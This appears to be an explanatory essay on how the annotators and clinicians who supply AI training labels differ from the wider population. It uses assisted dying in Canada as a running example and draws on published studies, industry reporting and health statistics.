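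Objectors may lack experience with MAID but still know a great deal that is relevant to it. According to *Medicalisation, suffering and control at the end of life*, most palliative care associations explicitly oppose assisted dying. Their members specialise in relieving suffering near death, which an annotator needs to understand when deciding whether any reasonable treatment remains.

These thresholds probably decide only a minority of cases. Ontario's reviewers found that 88 percent of MAID deaths in 2024 met every legal requirement and raised no complexities that needed further review, and only about 2.5 percent of deaths in 2023 and 2024 were under Track 2. But both figures exclude people whom assessors turned down, who may include some of the most borderline cases.

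### Splitting a task into three questions

The arguments for and against including objectors mostly concern different parts of the same task. It helps to separate the questions of skill, where the limits lie, and whether to act at all, and to name a target population for each.

To find the skill questions, a developer can ask whether two competent people who disagree could resolve their disagreement with more evidence or a closer reading of the rules. If they could, the label calls for skill. If they would still disagree about how much is too much, or how near is near enough, the label contains a limit. People can agree on both the skill question and the limit and still disagree about whether to act. For example, a clinician might agree that a patient is eligible for MAID and still believe that no doctor should provide it.

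| | Moderation: a nude photograph with a caption | Clinical: a request for MAID |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | What does the image show, and what does the slang mean? | What is the prognosis, and what treatments exist? |
| Whose judgment | Trained moderators and people who know the slang | Clinicians with expertise in the condition |
| Limits | Is the post degrading? | Is a remaining treatment reasonable? Is the decline severe? |
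| Whose judgment | The public where the platform operates, including objectors | Everyone qualified to assess, including objectors, with the patient's own values |
| Whether to act | Should the platform host explicit images? | Should MAID be lawful, and should it happen here? |
| Whose judgment | The company and lawmakers | Parliament, then the patient and the clinician |

In the case of the photograph, suppose the platform permits explicit images of consenting adults but bans degrading ones. Moderators can learn to identify nudity, and people who use the slang can explain whether the caption is an insult. Their views on pornography matter little for these tasks, so the developer should choose them for accuracy and need not specially recruit objectors.

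"Degrading" is different because the label depends on where people set the limit. The platform could list the features that count, such as an insulting caption, and tell moderators to apply the list. Díaz and colleagues accept that a developer may want to stop annotators from relying on their own experience when a dataset is meant to capture a platform's policy. Applying the label then becomes a matter of skill, but only because the policy's writers have already set the limit. If they were all comfortable with explicit material, the rules reflect their threshold, and even a perfectly balanced pool of annotators would reproduce it. The developer should therefore consult the wider population when writing the list or, if there is no list, when collecting the labels.

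An annotator who believes that nobody should publish explicit photographs might mark them all "remove". That is an honest answer to the third question, but it doesn't help the classifier tell degrading photographs from the others. The form could have separate questions about whether the post breaks the platform's limits and whether the platform should host this kind of material. Only the first answer would train the classifier, while the second would record the objection and could go to the people who set the policy.

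The running example shows roughly how much this might help. In it, 20 percent of objectors would rate the chatbot's answer about MAID acceptable. Suppose half of all objectors would reject any answer that helps somebody obtain MAID, while 40 percent of the other half would accept this one. The developer now asks everyone to assume that a chatbot may discuss MAID, and to judge only whether this answer does so appropriately. If the first half then judge as the second half do, the acceptance rate rises to 40 percent among objectors, 58 percent in the population and 67 percent in the pool. The error falls from 15 points to 9 because the rewording removes the disagreement about the practice itself. The remaining 9 points come from a real difference over limits, and correcting them would still require judgments from the missing objectors.

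In the clinical task, answering the skill questions requires knowledge of the disease. A palliative care physician who objects to MAID may be a better judge of what treatment could achieve than an experienced assessor from another field. But expertise can also cause mistakes. Díaz and colleagues cite a study in which medical experts were more likely than laypeople to say a text stated a medical relationship when it did not, because they already knew the relationship was real.

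The law and federal guidance partly fix the limits of the clinical task. Under the guidance, a capable person does not automatically become "incurable" by refusing all or most treatment, and the Criminal Code does not require a specific prognosis. A label that contradicts either point is wrong, whoever gave it. Within those limits, the law relies on professional judgment, and the profession includes people who refuse to take part. That is the reason for having the model learn from everyone qualified to assess. A developer could also include lawyers, ethicists and disability experts, as Ontario did on its 16-member review committee, which also has a member of the public.

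A model should not learn from annotators whether MAID should be available, because other people have the authority to decide that and can change their minds. On October 27, 2026, the Canadian government introduced a bill that would allow advance requests and cancel a planned extension of MAID to people whose only condition is a mental illness. The Department of Justice Canada's *Canada's medical assistance in dying (MAID) law* links the cancellation to medical experts' doubts about whether anyone can assess such cases safely and consistently. Disagreement over skill and limits can therefore change what the law permits, and labels collected under the old rules may be out of date.

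The three questions sometimes overlap. An objector who sets the limits so tightly that nobody qualifies is in effect answering the third question while appearing to answer the second. An assessor can also do the reverse, valuing a patient's choice so highly that they consider hardly any treatment reasonable once the patient has refused it. Giving annotators a few files that plainly meet the legal requirements and a few that plainly don't can reveal both kinds.

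Data from participating clinicians alone also has a legitimate use. If a hospital wants to forecast how many requests its assessors will approve next year, those assessors should supply every label, including the contestable ones. But it would be a mistake to present the same model's output as the view of the profession or as what the law requires.

### How annotation researchers handle the choice

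Many developers never decide whose judgments their model should learn. *A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023) summarises a study that surveyed 44 machine learning practitioners and interviewed 16. Most respondents recognised that annotators' diversity affects a dataset, but few acted on this when recruiting. Respondents often chose annotators by language or location, and they considered diversity less relevant to tasks that had known answers or needed subject expertise.

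Even survey researchers, who have more practice at defining populations, have not settled what the target population for labelling is. Eckman and colleagues raise the question in their 2026 course and leave it open. They also state in the slides that expertise matters more than representativeness in niche tasks. That seems right for questions of skill but much less convincing for questions about limits, because in a niche like MAID the developer would usually identify experts by whether they do the work, which objectors decline to do.

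According to the course, the usual three labels are too few to represent a population on any single item. In the MAID example, about 22 percent of three-person panels drawn from the whole target population would contain no objector (0.60³), compared with about 73 percent of panels drawn from the pool (0.90³). A developer can therefore aim for a representative mix only over the whole dataset, or collect many more labels on the items where limits matter most.

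Wang argues that the usual idea of representativeness relies on fixed social categories and overlooks how identities and experiences combine. This criticism applies strongly here because moral objection is not a demographic category. A pool that matches the population on age, sex and region could still contain hardly any objectors.

Díaz and colleagues see no single correct way to assemble a pool, and ask developers to explain their choice in writing. Their questions include whether certain perspectives should have priority, whether any would be harmful to include, and whether the pool includes the communities that a model could affect. In a hypothetical example, a team collecting toxicity ratings for 20,000 tweets recruits people with direct experience of online harassment and screens out anyone who fails to label several plainly toxic tweets as toxic. The team makes its pool unrepresentative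 on purpose and explains why. A developer who leaves out objectors to MAID could also give its reasons, which outsiders could then dispute.

The authors also warn about "predatory inclusion", in which a project brings marginalised people into a dataset without enough care for how it will use their data. Objectors are not necessarily marginalised, but they could fairly complain if a company built a product for a practice they reject and used their judgments to make the product seem more widely acceptable.

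Other researchers would keep the disagreement instead of looking for one right answer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and argues that developers should map the range of human judgments. It also describes annotators who give the answers they think the client wants because they fear losing pay. Objectors in the pool may do this too, and the data would then show less disagreement than there is.

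A project can be more selective by using Chew and colleagues' test for telling mistakes from stable differences, combining labels for most questions of skill and keeping the full spread for most questions about limits. But if only participating assessors label the MAID files, even the full spread will show how far they differ from one another but not from the colleagues who refused.

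## Finding where people leave annotation work

A finished dataset contains only the judgments of people who stayed. To find out who left, a developer needs to know how many people reached each stage, from the first invitation to the last label, and, as far as possible, why the others stopped.

Suppose the developer in the running example invites 1,000 people to rate the chatbot's answers about MAID. The figures below are again invented and produce the same pool as before.

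| | Accepters | Objectors | Total | Objectors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Applied | 588 | 200 | 788 | 25% |
| Passed the screen | 570 | 140 | 710 | 20% |
| Signed the consent form | 560 | 90 | 650 | 14% |
| Stayed to the end | 540 | 60 | 600 | 10% |

The developer normally sees only the totals, which look healthy because 60 percent of the people invited finish the job. But participation is 90 percent among accepters, compared with 15 percent among objectors. Accepters get through the four stages at 1.96, 1.38, 1.53 and 1.45 times the objectors' rate, and multiplying these ratios gives the full sixfold difference in participation.

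If the last three stages had lost both groups at the same rate, objectors would have remained 25 percent of the pool, and the pool's acceptance rate would have been 57 percent instead of 65. So about half of the 15-point error arises before anyone applies, when the developer probably has the fewest records.

To fill in the columns for accepters and objectors, the developer has to ask people whether they think MAID is wrong. The best place to ask is in the invitation, because people who have already left are much harder to reach. Whoever does the hiring should not see the answers, since applicants might reasonably fear being rejected for an honest answer. Even without that question, the developer can use ordinary project records to work out where to look.

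| Stage | Record to ask for | What else could explain a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The wording, how many people saw it, how many applied | Low pay, bad timing |
| Screen | Every applicant's answers, the answer key, who wrote the key | Carelessness, lack of skill |
| Consent | The form, how many refused and why, what happened to them | Worries about privacy |
| Items | Every item shown, its position, whether the annotator skipped it and why | Fatigue, an instruction to skip |
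| Departure | The date, the stated reason, recent items, who ended the contract | Layoffs, a better job |

### Invitations and warnings

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has an adult-content qualification that lets anyone posting a task restrict it to workers who have confirmed that they are adults and agreed to see potentially offensive material. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of offensive tweets, used this qualification and followed the platform's other rules for adult content, such as putting a warning in the task title.

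A worker who reads a task's warning and scrolls on does not appear in the finished data. If the developer posts other tasks on the same platform, worker IDs can help identify people who regularly take its uncontroversial tasks but never the contested ones at similar pay. The developer could then ask them why.

A fair number of workers may leave annotation tasks because of their content. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a survey of Mechanical Turk workers in which 23.7 percent named offensive content as a reason they don't complete a task, and 19.1 percent named questions about mental health. The survey didn't establish how many of these workers had a moral objection. It also found that 20.4 percent had answered questions on offensive content untruthfully. These workers are hard to find by tracing dropouts because they look like full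 participants.

The wording of a warning affects what a developer can learn from a refusal. If it mentions only "sensitive content", the developer can't tell whether people declined because of pornography, violence or assisted dying. In the same survey, 43.4 percent of workers most preferred a general warning and 30.9 percent a specific one. A specific warning lets workers make a better-informed choice and gives the developer more information about why people refuse, though it may also lead more objectors to decline.

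### Screening tests

OpenAI documented its screening for InstructGPT unusually well. Besides the agreement and writing tests described earlier, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the company asked applicants, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" It wanted a team that could recognise sensitive content across many areas, and it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. Someone who objects to pornography might be very good at recognising it, but if they would rather not look at it, they would have to say so, and the answer counted towards selection.

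The screen affected more than the sensitive work. The people who passed it ranked answers to all of the reward model's training prompts, and annotators marked only about 7 percent of those as sensitive. All nineteen annotators who answered a later voluntary survey were glad to have done the task. This is a good sign about working conditions, but the survey did not cover the applicants whom the screen had turned away.

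Many other screens are less systematic. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 people who post annotation tasks and found that they often relied on improvised qualification tests. When the data was poor, they tended to blame "bad actors" among the workers. An objector who failed such a test for disagreeing with the answer key would probably be grouped with bots.

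A developer can check for this by separating screening questions that test skill from those about limits. An applicant who knows the minimum age for MAID but disagrees with the answer key about whether an answer is too encouraging probably wasn't careless. If many rejected applicants show that pattern, the screen is removing a point of view. Sometimes that is intended, as in the example from Díaz and colleagues, where a team wants to keep out members of hateful online communities.

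Training after hiring can also work as a screen. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* (February 2025) describes a training document at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which calls the annotators for its chatbot Grok "tutors". The document gave tutors approved and rejected answers to political questions. For instance, tutors had to treat any answer short of "a hard yes" as a violation when a user asked whether white people can experience racism. One worker thought the training was meant to filter out people with left-leaning beliefs. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". Pass rates and departures by political outlook, if xAI recorded them, would help show whether the training filtered people out.

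Outsiders can rarely get such figures. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published about their annotators, and found that most of the detail came from a few early papers. OpenAI described about 40 contractors for InstructGPT but gave no further information on hiring for GPT-4 or later models. Meta tested Llama 2 annotators partly on their alignment with its guidelines on sensitive topics, but did not give their number or demographics. Alibaba did not explain in its Qwen reports how it chose annotators.

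Anthropic described its workers in some detail in its early paper. In its reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4, it instead explains that outside platforms engage and manage the workers, and it was still using such platforms in 2026. A developer that relies on these platforms may not hold the recruitment records, so before work starts, its contract should require the platform to supply them.

Some companies may have no annotators to report on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that every company assessed in 2023 was opaque about data labour, and that several clarified in 2024 that they used no human labour to create training data. If they used another model's judgments instead, the same questions apply to that model's annotators.

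### Refusing to sign

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, that in spring 2025 xAI sent its human data team a waiver asking them to accept exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content" and warning that the material could traumatise them. The Post obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. Some of the team were alarmed because xAI had hired them to help shape how Grok responds to users. The reporters don't mention anyone who refused to sign.

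Soon afterwards, human resources sent the team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. After such a change, the refusal rate on the waiver could fall to nearly zero simply because people who would have refused no longer get through the interview. A developer should therefore keep the interview answers as well as the forms, and note the date of every change in procedure.

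xAI workers did refuse a different form. In 2025 the company asked staff to record videos of their facial expressions for a project called Skippy, which would help Grok interpret human emotions. Citing documents that Business Insider had reviewed, Belanger (2025), in *xAI workers balked over training request to help “give Grok a face”*, reports that dozens of employees raised concerns and some would not sign the consent form. They worried that the company might make their likenesses say things they had never said, and they disliked giving it "perpetual" access to their data.

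This case shows that a refusal count needs context. More than 200 employees did not opt out, but Belanger does not say how many did, so readers cannot calculate a refusal rate from the article. It is also unclear how voluntary the project was. According to Particle.news' *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train ‘Ani’*, the Wall Street Journal later reported that a notice to tutors had called the recordings a job requirement, which the company denies.

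The refusals may not have skewed the data much. A person who fears misuse of their own face probably reads other people's expressions much as their colleagues do. The skew would be larger if people had refused because they thought flirtatious AI companions were wrong, and the next task was to rate a companion's replies. Belanger suspects that xAI's plans for such characters added to the unease. A consent form could let people tick separate reasons for refusing, such as privacy, distress and moral objection, or give no reason.

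### Skipped items and departures

OpenAI's interface for InstructGPT had a "Skip" button beside "Submit". A skip is useful evidence only if the system stores the item and the reason, and the developer knows what annotators were told to do. Siddiqui and colleagues report that people on several xAI teams were originally supposed to skip sexual and other sensitive material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 that had changed, and one worker on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. Under the original policy, a skipped nude image indicates that the annotator followed instructions, but after the change it might indicate an objection.

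Fatigue can look like objection too. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people annotated Icelandic blog comments, and tasks later in the sequence received fewer annotations. The researchers suspected fatigue or prioritisation and suggested randomising the task order for each annotator. This would also help to identify objectors, because if annotators still skipped contested items more often than uncontroversial ones in the same positions, fatigue alone would be a poor explanation.

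Resignations are harder to interpret because people often leave for several reasons. Business Insider (2025) reported in September that xAI workers had encountered explicit material, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The report, which Tangermann summarises in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, drew on twelve current and former workers, one of whom had quit over the amount of upsetting material. That sounds more like distress than conscientious objection, although the person may well have felt both.

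Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports that the company dismissed at least 500 of the 1,500 people on its annotation team while it continued to hire tutors with specialist knowledge in fields such as medicine and finance. A simple headcount would have misled anyone studying xAI at the time, because at least a third of the annotators lost their jobs for reasons that may have had nothing to do with their views, and any later change in the labels could reflect the new mix of expertise.

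Some people who appear to resign leave because they are failing a quality screen. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers could see their approval ratings and needed to stay above 96 percent. Of 267 workers, 200 stopped when their rating fell below that level. When the threshold was 70 percent, almost all of the 300 workers carried on even if they fell below it. The researchers concluded that workers tend to keep the same strategy and leave if it stops succeeding. The experiment concerned accuracy, but the same could happen to an objector whose rating drops each time they disagree with the answer key on a contested item. The record would show a voluntary departure, so the developer should check the person's recent rejections before accepting that description.

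Developers can also compare the people who left with those who stayed. *A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers* (2024) did this for a study that 55 of 77 workers completed. Neither gender nor cultural attitudes to time differed significantly between the two groups. But with only 22 leavers, the test would probably have missed even a 20-point difference in a trait that about half of workers have. The comparison also covers only measured traits. In the MAID example, 60 percent of the people who quit after signing are objectors, compared with 10 percent of those who stay. A small survey that included a question about MAID would detect that difference, but a comparison of age and sex might not.

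### People who cannot refuse

Using any of these records means assuming that people know what the work is for and can afford to turn it down. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, is the best-known case where some workers didn't know. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's involvement, and some resigned. In 2019, The Intercept reported that Google had also used crowdworkers, through the company Figure Eight, to label images for Maven, and that these workers did not know the purpose.

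The secrecy took away the crowdworkers' chance to object, but it probably had little effect on the labels, since a pacifist and a soldier are likely to draw the same box around a truck. If the task had been to judge whether a vehicle was a legitimate target, the workers' views could have affected the labels a great deal, and the purpose would also have been much harder to hide.

Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide, without guidance or informed consent. Stanford students heard about the case from Turkopticon, a worker-run organisation that supports people on Mechanical Turk. One of the students, Zach Robertson, explained that many annotators depend on income from annotation and don't feel able to choose another project, since the disturbing work may be their best-paying option.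 Robertson earned $100 an hour writing difficult reasoning questions for OpenAI, but had read of contractors elsewhere receiving $1 to $2.

Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports on Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan annotator who spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame and then worked a second job as the human behind AI "sex bots". Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, eventually stopped working for AI companies, and is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against strict non-disclosure agreements. These agreements can also make dropouts harder to trace, if former annotators fear that explaining why they left would breach the terms.

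Financial need can make a pool look more balanced than it would if people chose freely whether to take part. If need raised objectors' participation in the MAID example from 15 percent to 50 percent, they would make up 27 percent of the pool, and its acceptance rate would fall from 65 to 56 percent, much closer to the true 50. But if half of these objectors rated answers as accepters do, for fear of losing the job, the rate would rise to 63 percent. The pool would then look fairly representative to the developer, but the data would be nearly as skewed as before. So low refusal rates among poorly paid annotators are weak evidence that few of them object.

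### Objection to AI, and users who volunteer

Some people may refuse all annotation because they object to AI itself. If so, their judgments would be missing from every chat model's training data, whatever the subject, and comparing projects would not reveal their absence. This is a plausible hypothesis, but testing it would require asking annotators and a random sample of the public the same questions about AI.

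The limited evidence shows that many annotators have serious doubts about AI. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 74 percent were concerned about AI spreading disinformation and 54 percent about surveillance, while 52 percent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. A union helped run the survey, so discontented workers may have been more likely to answer. 86 percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, which could explain why critics of AI do the work anyway. Respondents who worried about AI also did not necessarily think it was wrong to build it.

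Companies that collect training data from their own staff add another filter, because people choose an employer partly for what it does. Hong (2026), in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*, reports that Musk told SpaceX employees in August 2026 that Grok would train on the company's information, including their work, and inherit their "thoughts and ideas and beliefs". SpaceX has not published details of what data it will use, but the data will include nothing from engineers who would never work there. Hong also describes a Meta programme that recorded employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to teach AI agents how people use computers. About 1,600 employees signed a petition against it. Researchers can use a petition like this to count objectors even when their data stay in the training set.

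Data from users depend on a series of voluntary steps. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took user prompts only from its Playground, a website for trying out models, where an alert told users that OpenAI might train on what they typed. It took at most roughly 200 prompts from each organisation. These users supplied about 80 percent of the prompts for the reward model, although hired annotators ranked the answers. People who stayed away because of the alert, or who never used the Playground, therefore had no influence on which questions users contributed.

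Users who see an answer also choose whether to rate it. Suppose everyone in the target population sees the chatbot's answer about MAID. Half find it acceptable, and 1 percent of them press "thumbs up". Of the other half, 3 percent press "thumbs down". Only 25 percent of the feedback is then favourable, an error of 25 points in the opposite direction from the annotator pool's. If dissatisfied users close the app instead, the feedback could be far too favourable. The developer should record how many people saw each answer and survey a random sample of those who gave no rating.

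Payment may bring in people who wouldn't otherwise volunteer, as long as they trust the company. Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026) reports that xAI offered to pay employees who contributed their own returns as training data, but had not paid them two months later. The delay probably made it harder to recruit volunteers again.

### Whether people left or changed

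Labels can also drift because the work changes the people who stay. Suppose that over six months the MAID pool's acceptance rate rises from 65 to 72 percent. Objectors may have left, or annotators may have become used to answers that once troubled them. If the developer has kept annotator IDs, it can split the rise into two parts:

total change = (stayers' early rate − everyone's early rate) + (stayers' late rate − stayers' early rate)

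Suppose all the objectors have left and all the accepters remain. The accepters' rate in the first month was already 70 percent, so departures account for 5 of the 7 points, and a change among those who stayed accounts for the other 2. The developer can do this calculation without knowing who objects to MAID.

The split needs comparable items at both times. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on preference training, describes how annotators' absolute scores drifted as the model changed and they got used to its new output. An annotator who sees steadily better answers may mark an average one down without any change in moral outlook. Repeating a fixed set of items every month reduces this problem, though people may remember their earlier answers. The split can also understate exposure effects if the annotators the material changed most are the ones who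 quit.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* sets out a fuller audit for such effects. It distinguishes an annotator's stable traits, such as moral beliefs, from their state while working, such as mood and attention. Distressing prompts might affect that state directly, or strain from another job, such as content moderation, might carry over into rating chatbot answers. The paper predicts that the longer annotators are exposed to distressing content, the more they will prefer answers that offer unconditional emotional validation.

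If a fraction f of judgments come from people in an altered state that shifts their preferences by δ, the average shifts by f × δ. In one of the paper's examples, 20 percent of judgments shift by 15 points, which moves the average by 3. That is small compared with the 15-point shift from missing objectors. But if it changed an even split to 53–47, the formula for the final chat model, with β at 0.1, would amplify that to a preference of about 77 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the size of the effect in real preference data is unknown.

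The audit needs timestamps, annotator IDs, each person's previous assignments and the share of distressing prompts they have recently seen. With these, a developer can check whether judgments drift within a session and whether many annotators shift at the same time. The developer should then adjust for changes in topic, model version and instructions. If the drift disappears after this adjustment, the evidence for an exposure effect is weaker. The developer should also record when management changes, as with the new head of xAI's human data team reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

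Timestamps alone can't establish why an annotator stopped working. An annotator in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) would "just keep going" on other tasks but had to walk away from the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech. Workers who labelled offensive tweets for *Agreeing to Disagree* averaged sessions of only 20 minutes, which the researchers took as a sign that annotation was not their main occupation. Comparing the same person's sessions on distressing and ordinary material would help distinguish these explanations, as would asking them why they stopped.

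Dropout and exposure to distressing material need different remedies. If the material is changing the annotators who stay, rest, rotation or a move to other work may make their judgments steadier. These measures would not recover the judgments of objectors who left in the first month or never applied.

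## Finding which clinicians stand behind decision records

A developer who collects past clinical decisions usually has no list of clinicians who declined to take part, because nobody invited them. The audit has to start with the decisions and trace them to the people who made them. The developer counts the distinct decision makers, works out how unevenly they shared the cases, and estimates how many other clinicians could have made such decisions but never did.

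Canada publishes enough data on medical assistance in dying (MAID) to try to work out which clinicians made the recorded decisions without opening patient files. According to Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025), 22,535 requests reached an outcome in 2024. Of these, 16,499 ended in an assisted death and 4,017 in death from another cause. Another 692 people withdrew their requests, and assessors found 1,327 ineligible. The assisted deaths involved 2,266 practitioners, an average of about seven deaths each.

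Those were still the latest national figures in June 2026, when Nicole Ireland used them in the Canadian Press article *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada*. British Columbia has newer data. The B.C. Ministry of Health's *Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD) Statistical Report 2025* covers 3,189 deaths, about 6 percent more than in 2024, and breaks them down by the prescriber's specialty. It doesn't give the number of prescribers, so readers can't tell whether a few clinicians or many handled those deaths.

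### Practitioners and their caseloads

The figure of 2,266 practitioners appears to leave out those who only assessed patients, because Health Canada groups practitioners by how many times they provided MAID during the year, and the groups start at one. Two independent practitioners must confirm that each patient is eligible, so the 16,499 deaths required about 33,000 eligibility judgments, and some of the people who made them may not be among the 2,266. Anyone training a model to predict eligibility therefore needs an identifier for each assessor as well as for the person who gave the drugs.

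The practitioners shared the work very unevenly. In this table, the counts marked "about" follow from Health Canada's percentages.

| Times a practitioner provided MAID in 2024 | Practitioners | Share of practitioners | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 775 | 34.2% | 4.7% |
| 2–10 | 1,112 | 49.1% | 28.4% |
| 11–20 | about 197 | 8.7% | 17.6% |
| 21–30 | about 79 | 3.5% | 11.9% |
| 31 or more | 102 | 4.5% | 37.5% |

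The busiest 8 percent of practitioners handled almost half of the deaths. To summarise this in one number, a developer can square each practitioner's share of the cases, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. If everybody handles the same number of cases, the result is the number of practitioners, and it falls as a few people handle a larger share. By this measure, Canada's 2,266 practitioners are equivalent to about 560 equal contributors if everyone in a row handled that row's average. The true figure must be somewhat lower, because caseloads also vary within each row.

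This matters if busy practitioners judge differently from occasional ones. Suppose the 102 busiest would approve 80 percent of some borderline kind of request and everyone else would approve 60 percent. The average practitioner would then approve 61 percent. But if the busiest also handle 37.5 percent of those requests, the approval rate in the records would be 67.5 percent even if no clinician objected to MAID, and a model would learn that rate.

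The concentration of decisions among a few practitioners can also inflate a model's test scores. Developers often set aside a random tenth of the cases for testing, and in these data the same busy practitioners would appear in both the training and test sets. The model could then score well by learning their habits. Setting aside all the cases of some practitioners gives a better estimate of how well the model would predict decisions by people who weren't in its training data.

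Track 2, for patients whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable, has the opposite problem of too few cases per practitioner. Roughly 440 practitioners handled only 732 such deaths, and 310 of them handled just one. We can learn almost nothing from one case about where a practitioner sets the limits. The cases are also concentrated in Quebec, which had 452 of the 732.

Of the 102 busiest practitioners, just over a third provided no Track 2 deaths. Health Canada doesn't give their reasons. Some may find Track 2 assessments too long or complex, and others may accept MAID for dying patients but think it wrong for anyone else. A developer should therefore define objectors separately for each track, because a practitioner can accept one practice and object to the other.

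### Clinicians who never appear

The number of absent clinicians depends on who could have taken part. Physicians and nurse practitioners of any specialty can provide MAID, but family doctors do most of it, so they are a reasonable starting point. Coast Reporter's *Canada sees drop in number of family physicians for the first time* reports 48,264 family doctors in 2023. About 2,100 of the MAID practitioners in 2024 were physicians. Even if all of them were family doctors, more than 95 percent of the country's family doctors would be missing from the records.

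It would be easy to read too much into that. Suppose every family doctor were willing, and the 16,499 deaths fell among them at random. The average would be 0.34 deaths per doctor, and the standard formula for rare, independent events gives the share of doctors with none:

share with no cases = e^(−0.34) ≈ 71%

Even if no family doctors refused, most would be absent from a year of records and about 14,000 would appear. The actual number who appear is at most 2,100. Conscience could account for part of that difference, as could practical reasons like those clinicians gave in Saskatchewan, or a health authority's decision to send most requests to a few experienced people.

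A clinician's absence from the records is more informative over a longer period. A third of the practitioners in the 2024 data provided MAID only once that year, and many of them could easily have had no case at all. Someone who has worked for ten years in a region where patients often ask for MAID, and has never assessed a request, is much more likely to have a reason for not taking part.

Italy is a useful comparison because it counts objectors directly. AOGOI (2026), the association of Italian hospital gynaecologists, reports from the health ministry's latest figures that 57.1 percent of gynaecologists were conscientious objectors to abortion in 2023, down from 60.5 percent in 2022. The rate varies widely by region. For 2022, AOGOI gives 90.9 percent in Molise, 81.5 percent in Sicily and 25 percent in Valle d'Aosta.

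A developer who knows how many clinicians object can estimate how large the error might be. If only non-objectors supply the judgments, the error is the objectors' share of the profession multiplied by the difference between the two groups' judgments. If the 50-point difference in the running example also applied to some judgment about abortion care, Italian records would be off by about 29 points nationally, 45 in Molise and 12.5 in Valle d'Aosta. Because the error varies by region, no single correction would work for a model trained on pooled national records.

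The 57.1 percent figure covers people who formally refuse, whatever they believe. That is close to what a developer needs to work out who is missing, but it is less helpful for predicting how they would have judged.

Even when many doctors object, those who remain may be numerous enough to share the decisions without being overworked. The Italian health ministry's report to parliament, *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione della legge concernente norme per la tutela* (Ministero della Salute, 2026), gives an average of 0.8 abortions a week for each non-objecting gynaecologist in 2023, based on a total of 65,746. The average exceeded five a week at only eight of 349 facilities. The ministry concludes that any problems with access probably come from how regions organise the service and not from the number of objectors. That conclusion has no bearing on whether the remaining gynaecologists judge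 as the whole profession would, because a service can run smoothly even when its doctors are very unrepresentative of the profession.

The pool of clinicians also changes over time. The number of non-objecting gynaecologists grew by 11 percent in a year and by 34.9 percent between 2014 and 2023, so a developer who combines ten years of records should repeat the audit for each year.

### How willing clinicians differ from the rest

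Clinicians who take part can differ from those who don't in specialty as well as in moral views. In *Attitudes Toward Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide Among Norwegian Palliative Care Physicians*, 10.3 percent of palliative physicians said they might be willing to help with a patient's suicide if Norway legalised it, compared with 20.5 percent in a general sample of physicians. Twelve percent of the palliative physicians and 23.8 percent of the general sample were undecided. If people acted on these answers, palliative physicians, who know most about relieving suffering near death, would be about half as likely to appear in the records as other doctors.

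The pattern was similar within palliative care. Only 3 of the 52 respondents with Norway's highest formal qualification in the field were willing, compared with 9 of the 65 without it. People with the qualification made up 44 percent of the respondents but only a quarter of the willing. If participating doctors turned out to be more optimistic or more pessimistic than others about what treatment can achieve, a developer would have trouble telling whether values or training explained the difference.

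These numbers are small. Only 117 of the 285 physicians invited replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. Respondents were also predicting their behaviour under a law that doesn't exist. Their views on assisted dying only loosely matched their willingness to take part, since some opponents were willing and some supporters were not.

Canadian data suggest that the Norwegian result may not apply elsewhere. Among deaths for which Health Canada has the physician's specialty, palliative medicine accounts for 18.1 percent in Track 1 and 10.7 percent in Track 2. In British Columbia's 2025 figures, palliative specialists handled only 3 percent of deaths, while family doctors handled 71.7 percent. The province may classify family doctors with palliative training differently. If the difference is real, a model trained on British Columbia's records would learn much less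 from palliative specialists than one trained on national records.

Objectors' expertise can also reach the records indirectly. Practitioners consulted other health professionals in 23.4 percent of Track 1 assessments and 43.7 percent of Track 2 assessments. Palliative care specialists were among those consulted most often for Track 1. A specialist who would never approve a request for MAID may still have told the assessor which treatments remained. The audit should record these consultations separately, because the specialist answered a question of skill and someone else decided whether the request fell within the limits.

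People who choose this work may also already have views about the rules. Most of the New Zealand practitioners, for example, found their country's criteria too strict. Such views could affect decisions on files where the criteria leave room for judgment, and a count of specialties and caseloads would not reveal them.

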